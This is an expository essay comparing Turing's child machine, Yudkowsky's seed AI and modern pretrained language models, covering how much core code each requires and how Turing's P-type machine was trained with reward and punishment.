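# Turing's Child Machine and the Seed AI: Two Ways to Start Small, Compared with Today's Pretrained Models

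## What a child machine, a seed AI and a pretrained model are

In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing suggested building an intelligent machine by writing a program that resembles a child's mind and then educating it, rather than trying to program an adult mind. He called such a program a child machine. About fifty years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI), proposed another way to start small. His seed AI is a program that can understand and modify its own design and keep improving it. Each improvement makes the program better at producing the next, a process called recursive self-improvement.

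The language models behind today's chatbots and coding assistants are made in a third way. Engineers fix the design of a neural network, train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection, and then train it further to behave as they want. Researchers call the result a pretrained model. Like the other two, it starts with a modest amount of human programming and, if things go well, ends with far more ability than the programmers put in. In Turing's scheme the extra ability comes from a teacher, and in Yudkowsky's it comes from the program's work on itself. In a language model it comes mostly from the text, with some teaching afterward.

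### Turing's proposal

Turing developed the idea in stages. In a 1947 lecture, quoted in Proudfoot's chapter *Child machines*, he said, "What we want is a machine that can learn from experience." The machine would learn by altering its own instructions. He was already comparing it to a pupil who learns a great deal from a master and then adds more by working alone.

In 1948 Turing wrote a report, *Intelligent Machinery*, for the National Physical Laboratory in England, where he was designing a computer. He hypothesized that an infant's cortex is an "unorganised machine", one built largely at random, and that suitable training can organise it into a universal machine or something close to one. A universal machine can carry out any calculation, given the right program. Turing sketched several unorganised machines and tried to train one, the P-type machine, on paper with signals for pleasure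 and pain. He also considered building an artificial man with television cameras, microphones and wheels, and letting it roam the countryside to find things out. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to a thinking machine, but too slow and impracticable, so he turned to a "brain" with hardly any body.

The best-known version is the last part of Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Most of that paper concerns the imitation game, in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to work out which is which. Turing forecast that in about fifty years computers would play it so well that an average questioner, after five minutes, would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting the answer right. He then had to say how anyone might write the program. Writing it all out by hand looked too slow to him, so he asked how an adult human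 mind gets to be the way it is, and he found three components:

- the initial state of the mind, say at birth;
- the education it receives;
- other experience, which nobody would call education.

Turing's child machine is a program that starts with something like a child's mind and develops an adult one through teaching. He guessed that a child's brain is like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets", and he hoped there was so little mechanism that it would be easy to program. He expected teaching to involve rewards and punishments, and he also wanted a separate channel through which a teacher could give orders in some language. He did not expect to get the child right first time. An experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learnt, and then try another. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the experimenter's judgment in place of natural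 selection.

Turing said he did not know what to teach the machine first, and that people should try two approaches. One was to start with something abstract, such as chess. The other was to buy the machine the best sense organs available and teach it to understand and speak English by pointing at things and naming them.

In a 1951 talk, Turing restated the plan in more general terms. He proposed starting with a comparatively simple machine and exposing it to a suitable range of "experience" until it became more elaborate and could cope with many more situations. He now called education practically essential for getting a reasonably intelligent machine in a reasonably short time, and thought the analogy with humans was enough to suggest this. The proposal never had much more argument behind it. Turing had conceded in 1950 that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his views, and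 his own attempts at teaching a machine were small.

Other people soon used the phrase "child machine" for their own work. Anthony Oettinger, at Cambridge, applied it to a 1951 program that went on simulated shopping trips and remembered which shop stocked which goods. Proudfoot follows the idea into robotics, to machines such as Cog, a humanoid torso with cameras for eyes that people trained to reach for objects. Turing's own text does not require a child machine to have a body. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, to show that education can succeed as long as teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. This matters for any comparison with language models, which learn mostly from text.

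### Yudkowsky's seed AI

The mathematician I. J. Good anticipated the idea behind the seed AI in a 1965 passage that Bostrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence*. Good argued that designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good had been chief statistician in Turing's wartime code-breaking team. Donald Michie, who worked with both men at Bletchley Park, later recalled that the three of them formed a sort of discussion club about the child machine and how to educate it.

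Good's argument starts from a machine that already outclasses everyone and leaves out how people get to that point. The seed AI belongs to the earlier stage, when the system is still weak and human programmers still do most of the work.

The discussion site LessWrong credits Yudkowsky with coining the term "seed AI", which had appeared by June 2001 in a section heading of his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*. His *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) defines a seed AI most fully, as "an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". To understand itself in this sense, the system must have access to its source code and grasp what a piece of that code is for and, at a later stage, how the piece contributes to its intelligence as a whole. Without this understanding, it could still change itself but would have no good way to tell which changes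 to make.

Yudkowsky's seed AI starts as a set of primitive, awkward subsystems that together make up a complete if feeble mind. These subsystems are its core, which in this report means whatever the builders must write before any learning or self-improvement begins. Yudkowsky explicitly denies that a seed AI avoids the problem of general intelligence by "bootstrapping from an unintelligent core". Popular accounts often leave out this part of the definition, and people tend to picture a tiny, stupid program that rewrites itself until it is brilliant. Instead, the system uses what intelligence it has to help build the rest. In the early phases the programmers' improvements far outweigh the machine's, and strong recursive effects come only after the system has acquired considerable general intelligence.

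LessWrong's entry defines a seed AI more strictly, as one that rewrites its source code "without human intervention" and probably starts with minimal intelligence. That definition excludes any system with even one engineer in the cycle, whereas under Yudkowsky's 2002 definition we should expect to see first a long period in which people and the machine share the work. "Seed AI" is used here in Yudkowsky's sense, because his own text is the better guide to what he expected.

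In a February 2002 mailing list post titled *Re: Seed AI milestones*, Yudkowsky discussed what separates a seed AI from a program that only learns. He was replying to Ben Goertzel, another AI researcher, who had distinguished several kinds of self-modification. A human brain acquires better habits of learning but keeps its low-level learning machinery fixed. An imaginary brain might insert new neurotransmitters into itself, and another might replace its neurons with some other structure. Yudkowsky classed the ordinary brain's changes as "weak" self-improvement, or learning, and those of the two imaginary brains as "strong" self-improvement.

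His example of weak self-improvement is human culture. Knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, so it accumulates faster and faster, but the brains acquiring it have stayed much the same. In strong self-improvement, the gains improve whatever is doing the improving. He therefore warned against assuming that a seed AI would grow exponentially as culture has. Its early progress might well be slower than exponential, and its later progress might be faster.

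### How a language model is made

Engineers begin by choosing an architecture, the fixed design of the network. Most language models use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. It is a stack of similar layers, and in each layer every position in a text can draw on information from the positions before it. The engineers choose the number and width of the layers, write the training program, and divide text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. There may be billions of them or more, and they start out random, so the network's output is gibberish at first.

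Then comes pretraining, the first and largest stage. The training program feeds the network a passage from a collection of web pages, books, computer code and so on. At each point the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one, and the program looks up which token really came next. If the network gave that token probability p, the penalty is −ln p. A probability of 0.01 costs about 4.6, a probability of one half about 0.7, and certainty costs nothing. The program then works out, for each weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the penalty, and by how much, and it moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

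new weight = old weight − (step size × slope of the penalty)

It repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, up to trillions of tokens. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token at each point. Some tokens are easy to predict, but to give high probability to the next line of a proof, or to the name at the end of a detective story, a network needs weights that capture a good deal about proofs and detective stories. The result, called a base model, continues text. Given a question, it may well produce an answer, or more questions like those on an exam paper.

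Fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into something people can use. Developers collect examples of good behaviour, typically requests paired with good replies, and train the model on them with the same prediction procedure. They then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several answers to a task, each answer gets a score, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores can come from a second network trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better, or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code passes its tests. Such a score is a reward signal, which measures how good the behaviour was but doesn't show how to improve it.

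The developers freeze the weights at release, so every user's conversation runs on the same weights. A user can still explain a new rule or paste in a document, and the model can work with it for the rest of the conversation because the text is part of the network's input. Some products also save notes and feed them back in during later conversations, but none of this changes the weights. To change them, the developers train again, sometimes from the existing model and sometimes from scratch with a revised architecture.

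These stages can be matched to Turing's three components in more than one way. If the child is whatever the programmers write, then it is the untrained network together with its training program. Pretraining is then mostly "other experience", since no teacher takes the model through the text lesson by lesson, and fine-tuning is the closest equivalent to education. Turing's pupil would presumably have had its lessons and its other experience together, whereas a language model is trained on a vast amount of text before it is taught. Someone could instead take the base model as the child, but a base model has already learned a great deal, so it is not the small, easily programmed starting point Turing hoped for. The first reading is closer to his words. The seed AI is harder to match, because an untrained network has no intelligence to apply to its own design. The earliest plausible candidate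 for Yudkowsky's intelligent core is a model at the end of its training.

### Who has compared the two ideas before

J. Storrs Hall, an American computer scientist, was early to discuss the child machine and the seed AI together, though he never uses the term "seed AI". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) begins with Turing's child machine and then asks whether any learning program could improve itself without limit. He does not distinguish a program that learns from one that redesigns itself. He counts Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from around 1980 that modified its own rules of thumb, among the attempts to follow Turing's advice. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) also opens with Turing's child program, which he describes as an early anticipation of self-improving software.

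Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) list Turing's writings of 1950 and 1951 among earlier discussions of the intelligence explosion. This is a generous reading of the 1950 paper, whose closest passage compares a mind to an atomic pile. Turing writes that an incoming idea dies away in most minds, but that in a few "supercritical" minds one idea sets off a whole theory, and he asks whether a machine could be like that. The passage does not mention a machine that designs a better machine.

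Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, separates the two properties properly in *Superintelligence*, where he presents the seed AI as a variation on Turing's idea. He thinks Turing pictured a child machine with a more or less fixed architecture that develops by taking in content, whereas a seed AI can improve the architecture itself. Yudkowsky had drawn nearly the same distinction in 2002 between weak and strong self-improvement, with the child machine corresponding to the weak kind. The agreement should not count as independent confirmation, because Goertzel (2015), reviewing the book in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, argues that nearly all of its core ideas appeared earlier or at the same time in Yudkowsky's work.

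The contrast fits what Turing wrote in 1950 fairly well, since he said that the rules changed by learning are of a humbler kind than the rules that govern the machine throughout. It fits his 1947 lecture less well, because a machine that alters its own instructions is at least on the way to altering its design. Bostrom's sentence is a reasonable summary, but it would be a mistake to quote it as Turing's view.

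*The Child Machine vs the World Brain* (Sammut, 2013) compares Turing's child machine with H. G. Wells's World Brain, a permanent store that would make all human knowledge available to anyone. Sammut argues that machine learning began with the child machine and had recently been concentrating on the World Brain. A pretrained model resembles both, because it first learns from something like Wells's store and then receives instruction, like Turing's child machine.

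### What it takes to have anticipated something

Muggleton, writing for the centenary of Turing's birth, finds that the 1950 paper foresaw many of the trends of the following half century in AI. It did, but a paper with so many suggestions was likely to get some right. A narrower test of anticipation is more useful. The author must have stated an expectation about a particular part of the machine that can be checked against how today's models work. Turing's hope that the child's mechanism would be small passes this test, as does Yudkowsky's claim that even a primitive general intelligence needs a whole set of specialised subsystems. Turing's hope that machines will one day compete with people in every purely intellectual field fails because it describes an outcome and not a part of the machine.

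Turing recommended a line of research and admitted that he didn't know which version would work. Yudkowsky described the sort of system he thought AI researchers ought to build, and much of his chapter concerns what might happen after they succeeded. Neither was forecasting language models, so differences between their proposals and today's models show that developers took a different approach, but not that the proposed approaches couldn't work.

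The seed AI is also harder to refute than the child machine, which is not a point in its favour. Turing forecast success in the imitation game by around the year 2000 and offered the child machine as the way to get there. Yudkowsky's definition has no date and places dramatic self-improvement late in the process, so a model that does not redesign itself may be at too early a stage. For now, we can test only its claims about what must be in place before self-improvement can start to produce gains.

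## How much must be written before learning starts

### Turing's estimate of the labour

Turing's case for the child machine begins with an estimate of how long it would take people to write a program that plays the imitation game well. To guess how much storage such a program would need, he started from the brain, whose capacity was estimated at 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He favored the lower values, and supposed that people use only a very small fraction of this storage for the higher types of thinking and most of it for keeping visual impressions. A machine that converses by typed message can do without most of those impressions, so Turing wrote that he would be surprised if it needed more than 10⁹ bits, at least against a blind opponent.

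For comparison, Turing put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10⁹ bits. The computer at Manchester, where he then worked, held about 165,000 bits by his own count, so the 10⁹ bits he was asking for were about six thousand times as much. He regarded 10⁷ bits as practicable already and expected engineers to manage the rest.

The difficulty was filling the store. Turing reckoned that he wrote about 1,000 digits of program a day. At that rate 10⁹ digits take one person a million days, and he suggested that about sixty people might do the job in the fifty years he had allowed:

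60 people × 1,000 digits × 365 days × 50 years ≈ 1.1 × 10⁹ digits

Turing's estimate holds only if all sixty programmers write every day of the year. With 250 working days a year, they would finish about three quarters of the program. Turing also assumed that nothing "went into the waste-paper basket", though in practice programmers discard some of their work. He concluded that some quicker method was desirable.

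A large software company could pay for three thousand years of labour today, so Turing's estimate is a weaker argument against writing an adult mind by hand than it looks. He had a better argument a few pages earlier, in his reply to people who deny that humans are machines. He agreed with them that nobody can write rules of conduct to cover every situation. Suppose the rule is to stop at a red light and go at a green one, and both lights come on together. A programmer can add a rule for that case, but another case that the rules don't cover will come up later. Hiring more programmers would not solve this problem.

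### The notebook

Turing's solution was to begin with a nearly blank notebook and add most of those 10⁹ bits after learning starts. In an aside he remarks that "mechanism and writing are from our point of view almost synonymous". A computer stores its instructions and data together, as the same kind of digits, so a fact about France and a rule for long division both take up room in the notebook. The finished notebook still holds about 10⁹ bits, but programmers write only the first few pages, and education and other experience fill the rest.

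Turing assumed that educating the machine would take about as much work as educating a human child. If the education lasted twenty years, the machine would have to take in about 137,000 bits a day, more than a hundred times what Turing could write in a day. Teaching would therefore take less work than programming only if the machine could absorb information far faster than a programmer can write it.

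Turing never said how small the child machine's initial mechanism would be. In 1950 he wrote that a child's brain was "presumably" like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets, and he hoped that something like it would be easy to program. He had given his reasons two years earlier in a report for the National Physical Laboratory. He argued there that some parts of the brain are definite circuits for definite purposes, such as breathing, sneezing and following a moving object with the eyes. He thought the elementary analysis of shapes and sounds probably worked this way too, but that intellectual activities were too varied to. He attributed the difference between French and English speakers to training rather than to how the language areas of their brains grew. He inferred that large parts of the cortex have no settled function at birth, and so he called the infant cortex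 unorganised.

The example of language shows only that nobody is born knowing French. A child might still be born with a good deal of machinery for learning any language, and French and English children would share it.

A later essay, *Unorganized machines and the brain*, adds that DNA lacks the capacity to specify the position and connections of every neuron. Rough figures support this. Yudkowsky's 2002 chapter gives the brain a hundred billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses, the connections between them. Identifying one neuron among a hundred billion takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take nearly 4 × 10¹⁵ bits. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits. That is far too few to hold the list, so most of the wiring must come from general rules of growth, chance and experience. Still, 6 × 10⁹ bits is six times Turing's estimate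 for the whole adult machine. Much of the genome has no known function and the rest is also needed to build the body, but even one per cent of the genome would leave room for a large mechanism.

### The option of building logic in

Turing wrote that opinions may vary about how complex the child machine should be. It could be as simple as the general principles allow, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference. In a footnote, he added that the second kind of machine would not have to learn its logic.

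In this second design the store mostly holds definitions and propositions, each with a status such as established fact, conjecture, proved theorem or statement by an authority. Some propositions are commands, which the machine is built to carry out as soon as they are classed as well established. The logic need not be strict. Turing thought the machine could do without the hierarchy of types that logicians of the time used to avoid certain paradoxes. A rule of thumb, such as using only classes connected with ones the teacher has mentioned, would keep it from running into those paradoxes, much as people keep back from an unfenced cliff.

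The larger core would make the machine's reasoning valid, but the machine would still have to learn which valid moves are worth making. The rules of logic permit a very large number of moves at every step, and a reasoner who makes only valid ones can still be hopeless if most of them are pointless. Turing expected the machine to get its rules for choosing partly from the teacher and partly by its own induction. He gave no reason for preferring either design, and presumably he would have let experiments decide.

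In the late 1950s, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed something close to the second design. *Programs with Common Sense* describes a program that draws immediate conclusions from premises written in a formal language, most likely part of the predicate calculus. McCarthy did not want to start from a machine that tries out arbitrary behaviours, because interesting behaviours are extremely rare among the possible ones, and a small, useful change in what a machine does seldom corresponds to a small change in its program. Turing had favoured random search because he thought very many forms of behaviour would probably satisfy the teacher. Both could be right, since satisfactory behaviours could be very numerous and still be a tiny proportion of all possible behaviours.

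Training a neural network mostly avoids McCarthy's difficulty. A slight change in a weight makes a slight change in the output, and the training program calculates which way to move every weight instead of finding improvements by chance. Lists of logical propositions and ordinary computer programs do not respond to small changes in this gradual way.

### Yudkowsky's case against simplicity

In his 2002 chapter, Yudkowsky objects to the idea of a small, simple core. He complains that AI has absorbed blank-slate ideas from the social sciences, and that its researchers suffer from "physics envy". Physicists look for simple laws beneath complicated phenomena and win Nobel Prizes for finding them. AI researchers, he argues, had spent most of fifty years looking for a similar law of intelligence, and had dropped each candidate when the rest of the mind failed to follow from it. He adds that everyone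 already knows the bottom layer of an AI is ones and zeroes, but this helps a builder about as much as knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms without knowing which atoms go where.

Yudkowsky's positive argument comes from biology. The heart keeps an animal alive by supplying its other organs with oxygen, rather than by helping it run down prey as a sharper claw might. He thinks a mind is likewise made of interdependent parts, each specialised for some job inside the system. He arranges them in five levels: code, sensory modalities (systems such as vision), concepts, thoughts and deliberation.

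People overlook most of this machinery, partly because they can't observe their own brains storing memories and partly because everyone has it. To show why everyone has it, Yudkowsky imagines an eye that needs five genes. If each gene independently occurred in a fifth of the population, only one person in 3,125 (0.2⁵) would have a whole eye. Complicated organs therefore have to be nearly universal in a species. The differences people notice, such as those in intelligence, are slight variations on this shared machinery, and a researcher who focuses on them will underestimate how much there is to build.

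Evolution cannot plan ahead, so it produced complicated animals long before it produced general intelligence. Human designers can plan, so a seed AI can be general while it is still feeble. Yudkowsky warns that "primitive does not mean architecturally simple", so a seed AI's design may be very large even though it can do little at first.

Turing could have accepted much of this. His guiding principle in 1948, which Proudfoot (2017) quotes, was to begin with a machine that has "very little capacity to carry out elaborate operations". This principle is about ability, and it fits a seed AI in its first weeks quite well. The disagreement is over how little the builders have to put in.

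Yudkowsky gives no size for the core either. He says that complexity for its own sake is worse than useless, and his rule for builders is that the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks. It is hard to see what evidence could count against that rule. He is more definite about neural networks, which he groups with search trees and other methods that researchers reuse because anyone can set them up without first building something else. He grants that people can train a network on any problem where the path to a solution is gradual enough for the computing power available. But he considers networks generic tools, and "genericity is not the same as generality". He thinks such methods might support the early stages of a real design but cannot replace one.

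### The code in a modern language model

A language model begins as just such a generic tool, and its core takes little code. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has worked for about a decade on cutting it down. In *microgpt*, published in February 2026, he explains that 200 lines of Python are enough to train and run a small GPT, a transformer of the kind OpenAI builds. The file holds the text, splits it into tokens, sets up a network modeled on OpenAI's GPT-2, calculates the gradients, adjusts the weights and then generates new text. An earlier version had 243 lines, but Karpathy then noticed that he could simplify the gradient calculation, according to a remark of his quoted in *The Illustrated MicroGPT*.

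The toy network has 4,192 weights and learns from a list of names. At first it gives roughly equal probability to each of 27 tokens, the letters and a marker for the ends of names, so the average penalty is about ln 27, or 3.3. After about a minute of training on a laptop, the penalty falls to about 2.4, and the network produces new names that look plausible.

Another of Karpathy's programs, llm.c, trains networks of a more useful size. Willison (2024) puts its length at about 4,000 lines in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. It can train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in an hour and a half on a server with eight graphics processors. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019, so anyone can compare the program with what training produces. DeepSeek-V3, whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a larger case.

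The table assumes 50 characters per line of code and 8 bits per character. The last column gives the time one person would need at Turing's rate of 1,000 bits a day.

| | Size | Bits | Days of writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| microgpt, program | 200 lines | 8 × 10⁴ | 80 |
| llm.c, program | 4,000 lines | 1.6 × 10⁶ | 1,600 |
| Turing's guess for a complete player | | 10⁹ | 1 million |
| Smallest GPT-2, weights | 124 million, at 32 bits | 4 × 10⁹ | 4 million |
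| DeepSeek-V3, weights | 671 billion, mostly at 8 bits | 5.4 × 10¹² | 5.4 billion |

GPT-2's weights are about 2,500 times the size of the program that trains them. The ratio depends heavily on scale, because an engineer can increase the number of weights by changing a setting, without making the program longer. The weights of microgpt itself are only about three times the size of its code. Willison quotes Karpathy's remark that GPT-3, a far larger model, "didn't change too much at all" from GPT-2. Stored bits also overstate what a network has learnt, since engineers can often round the weights to 4 bits each with little harm. Doing so would shrink GPT-2's weights by a factor of eight, but they would still be hundreds of times the size of the code.

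At Turing's pace, one programmer could type out microgpt in under three months. His hope that the mechanism could be small has held up very well, probably better than the evidence he gave justified. His guess about the size of the finished notebook is harder to judge, because nobody knows the minimum needed. DeepSeek-V3 is thousands of times larger than his 10⁹, but much smaller models can also hold a passable conversation.

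Yudkowsky expected that builders would have to design the subsystems of a mind, but nobody wrote a part for grammar or arithmetic into GPT-2. He may still be right that a mind consists of specialized subsystems. Researchers have found that training produces components with particular jobs, which no engineer had to specify. Some of them, for example, detect an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever followed it.

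If the core of a seed AI has to be a model that has finished training, then a seed AI grown from a language model starts with a very elaborate design, as he expected, but programmers wrote hardly any of it.

### What the short program leaves out

Two hundred lines of Python need an interpreter to run them, and the standard one has hundreds of thousands of lines. Engineers who train large models usually also rely on libraries such as PyTorch, which organises the calculations on graphics processors. The count in the table is therefore too low if it is meant to cover all the software involved. Most of the missing software has nothing to do with learning, however, and the same interpreter also runs payroll programs. A standard result about program length also limits how much the choice of language can matter. If the shortest version of a program takes n bits in one general-purpose language, it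 takes at most n + c bits in any other, where c is the length of a translator between the two and is the same for every program. The 4,000 lines of llm.c, written in C and in a similar language for graphics processors, give a better idea of the size of a program that relies on little other software.

Karpathy says of what he left out of the 200 lines, "Everything else is just efficiency." That is true of the algorithm but a little misleading about the work involved. Training microgpt passes roughly 7,000 letters through 4,192 weights in a minute. The GPT-2 run that Willison describes passed ten billion tokens through 124 million weights, about forty billion times as much calculation. At microgpt's speed, it would take around 80,000 years. The thousands of extra lines in llm.c add little to the learning method, but without such software nobody would have found out what the method can do. The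 200 lines also cover only pretraining. Fine-tuning would add more code, probably hundreds or thousands of lines rather than millions.

A more serious objection is that the short program came out of a long search, which its length doesn't measure. Every few lines reflect a choice, such as how positions in the text exchange information or how to keep a signal from fading as it passes through many layers. Researchers made these choices over decades and discarded far more designs than they kept. Turing expected a search too, but he never estimated how many attempts it would take. His labour estimate left out discarded work, which turned out to be most of the work on the core.

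### McCarthy's well-designed child

A learner with almost nothing built in also seems unlike a real baby. Decades after his paper on common sense, McCarthy argued in *The Well-Designed Child* (1997) that a child's innate structure goes well beyond universal grammar, the inborn knowledge of language that the linguist Noam Chomsky had proposed. Evolution has fitted brains to the structure of the world, where objects go on existing when nobody perceives them and usually get from one place to another by passing through the points between. McCarthy thought that children very likely interpret what they see in terms of persistent objects, and that perceiving motion as continuous may be innate too.

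In a 2007 talk with the same title, McCarthy criticised the people who since 1950 had wanted to start with a blank baby machine and let it learn from experience. He called it the Lockean baby, after the philosopher John Locke. The date suggests he meant Turing, though he did not name him. The criticism is only partly fair to Turing, who also considered building logic into the machine. McCarthy was willing to bet that a blank learner would need a long time to infer that three-dimensional objects exist, because the senses respond only to surfaces. He did not think anyone had made an AI system that could do it.

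McCarthy wanted a robot child to start with the distinction between appearance and reality, and with the idea that objects come in kinds whose members share properties that nobody has discovered yet. It should also be able to recognise the parts of an object, work back from a goal to what it must do first, and introspect to some degree. This core would be far bigger than that of Turing's simplest child, and McCarthy admitted that he had "not even a sketch of a design".

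His main evidence was an experiment that the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke repeated in 1993 with two-month-old babies. One group watched an object pass behind a screen and another come out on the far side, timed as if the first had struck it. They watched this until they were bored. A control group didn't see it. The experimenters then removed the screen and showed both groups two versions. In one, the first object hit the second. In the other, it stopped short and the second moved off anyway. The control group looked at both versions for the same time, but the first group looked longer at the version without a collision. Babies look longer at what surprises them, so the first group had apparently inferred a collision behind the screen.

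McCarthy concluded that babies have innate expectations about how things move. But the babies already had two months of experience, so the experiment cannot rule out that they had learnt about collisions very quickly. The wider question is still open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* finds significant problems both in the view that people start with only perception and general learning mechanisms, and in the view that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules. Its argument against the first view is that learning takes time, and can be very dangerous when the thing to be learnt is crucial to survival. This argument is weaker for machines, because a neural network can make many mistakes about falling rocks without being harmed, and its builders can make up for a blank start with more training data and computing power.

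Language models also have an advantage that McCarthy's robot would lack, because they learn from the writing of people who already had the innate equipment, whatever it is. Those people use nouns for objects that persist, and they assume in their stories that other people have purposes. A current chatbot can easily explain that a ball behind a screen is still there, though its builders wrote in nothing about balls or screens. McCarthy's bet was about a learner that has to get this knowledge from its own senses, so a model trained on human writing does not really test it.

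### Byrnes's undiscovered core

In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that the short program that matters most, a "simple(ish) core of intelligence", is still to be discovered. He thinks it will be the basis of a different and much more powerful kind of AI that needs far less computing power. He cites the human brain as proof that such a core can exist. Evolution did not prepare brains for chess or particle physics, yet people learn both, so whatever does the learning has to be fairly general.

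On the size of the core, Byrnes is therefore closer to Turing than to Yudkowsky in 2002, who distrusted any search for a single essence. But he agrees with the Yudkowsky of that time that the generic methods now in use are missing something. He guesses that once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would take it to superintelligence, meaning ability far beyond people's in essentially every domain. By his account, the scenario *AI 2027* puts the same step at millions of person-years. He offers his own figure very loosely and bases it mainly on the simplicity of the core.

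A reader replying to *Foom & Doom 1* disputed that inference, since a simple core might still take a long time to turn into good algorithms. The history of language models supports this objection. The transformer was public in 2017 and its code is short, but getting from the first transformers to the chatbots people now use took several years of work on scale, data and fine-tuning. Byrnes could answer that a better learner would need less of this work, but he would have to know something about the core to be confident of that.

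Another reader of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that neuroscience is an old field and has not found the brain's core algorithm, if there is one. But the designers of the transformer owed little to neuroscience, and the next design might not need it either. The brain gives Byrnes only a loose upper limit on the length of the core algorithm. Even one per cent of the human genome is about 60 million bits, several hundred times the length of microgpt. A core of that size would be small compared with the weights of a modern model, but still very hard to find.

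## Teaching by reward and punishment

If programmers write only a small core, the machine has to get nearly everything else through teaching or experience. One teaching method Turing tried was reward and punishment. Turing (1950) defined a punishment signal as one that makes whatever the machine did shortly before it unlikely to happen again, and a reward signal as one that makes the events that led up to it more likely. He added that these definitions do not assume that the machine has feelings, so "pain" and "pleasure" are only names for two inputs.

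Turing had already tested the method on the P-type machine of his 1948 report. In a passage Proudfoot quotes, he reasoned that a child's training depends largely on rewards and punishments, so one input for reward and one for punishment ought to be enough to organise a machine.

### How the P-type machine works

A P-type machine is always in one of N numbered situations, and in each it performs a fixed act. The act may be visible to the teacher, such as printing a letter, and it may set a hidden memory unit to 0 or 1. The machine then moves from situation s to one of two possible next situations. Alternative 0 is the remainder of 2s on division by N, and alternative 1 is the remainder of 2s + 1. A remainder of zero stands for situation N.

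In some situations a memory unit settles which alternative the machine takes. In others a sense line does, which is a wire that the teacher can set to 0 or 1. The builder fixes these arrangements and no reward can change them. Everywhere else the choice is open, and the machine's table starts with a blank. Four rules fill in the blanks:

1. On reaching a blank, the machine picks 0 or 1 at random, writes the digit in tentatively and follows it.
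2. On reaching a digit, it follows the digit.
3. A pain signal erases every tentative digit in the table.
4. A pleasure signal makes every tentative digit permanent.

Turing suggested writing the tentative digits in pencil and the permanent ones in ink. His small example has five situations, one memory unit and one sense line:

| Situation | Act | What settles the choice | Next if 0 | Next if 1 |
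|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | training (blank) | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | B, and set memory to 1 | training (blank) | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | B | training (blank) | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | A, and set memory to 0 | sense line | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | C | memory unit | 5 | 1 |

Suppose the machine starts in situation 3 and the first two random digits are 0 and 1. In situation 3 it performs B, finds a blank, writes in 0 and goes to situation 1, the remainder when 6 is divided by 5. There it performs A, finds another blank, writes in 1 and returns to situation 3, the remainder when 3 is divided by 5. Both blanks now hold a digit, so the machine needs no more random choices. It alternates between situations 3 and 1, printing B, A, B, A, until someone interferes.

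Now let the teacher give a pain signal at the fifth moment, and let the next two random digits both be 0, with the sense line set to 1:

| Moment | Situation | Act | Digit followed | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | B | 0, new | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | A | 1, new | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | B | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | A | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 3 | B | 0, then pain erases both digits | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | A | 0, new | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | B | 0, new | 4 |
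| 8 | 4 | A | 1, from the sense line | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | A | 1, from the sense line | 4 |

The machine leaves its cycle at moment 6, but someone watching only the letters would see B, A, B, A as before until moment 9, when a second A in a row appears.

Pain only brings back the blanks, without guiding the machine towards better digits, and the new random digits had a one in four chance of matching the old ones and restarting the cycle. Pleasure is riskier. Had the teacher given a pleasure signal at moment 4, both digits would have become permanent. Nobody could then have got the machine out of the cycle, because pain erases only tentative digits and neither situation 1 nor situation 3 consults the sense line. Turing allowed pain to unsettle fixed features too when he described pleasure-pain systems in general, but the P-type's own rules don't provide for it.

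Each signal also applies to every tentative digit at once, so a teacher cannot reward one recent choice while punishing another.

### Training a larger one

Turing wanted to know whether this training could turn a P-type into a universal machine. He thought it probably could, but its memory units were scattered and would be hard to organise into a usable store. He therefore gave a larger machine, with about a thousand situations, a systematic external memory that it could read and write. He admitted that this made it considerably more organised than his A-type machine, a network of simple units connected at random.

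Turing first ran the machine under continuous pain. This erased every tentative digit as soon as the machine wrote it, so each open choice stayed random. He watched the machine's visible acts for some thousands of moments, varying some of the sense lines, until he could tell from those acts which situation it was in. With further runs and less pain, he worked out which situations depended on the sense lines and the memory units, which completed his reconstruction of the table.

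Next he decided which digit he wanted in each blank. Finally he let the machine wander again, giving it pleasure for each right choice and pain for each wrong one. He also recommended pain for irrelevant choices, because the machine might otherwise get trapped in a ring of situations unrelated to the task.

It worked, but Turing called the technique "a little disappointing" because it was not enough like the way people teach children. He had designed the finished machine before he gave the first useful reward, so the signals were a slow way of writing a program into a table he could not change directly. This differs from teaching a pupil to do something the teacher cannot spell out. He later said his machine learnt so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching.

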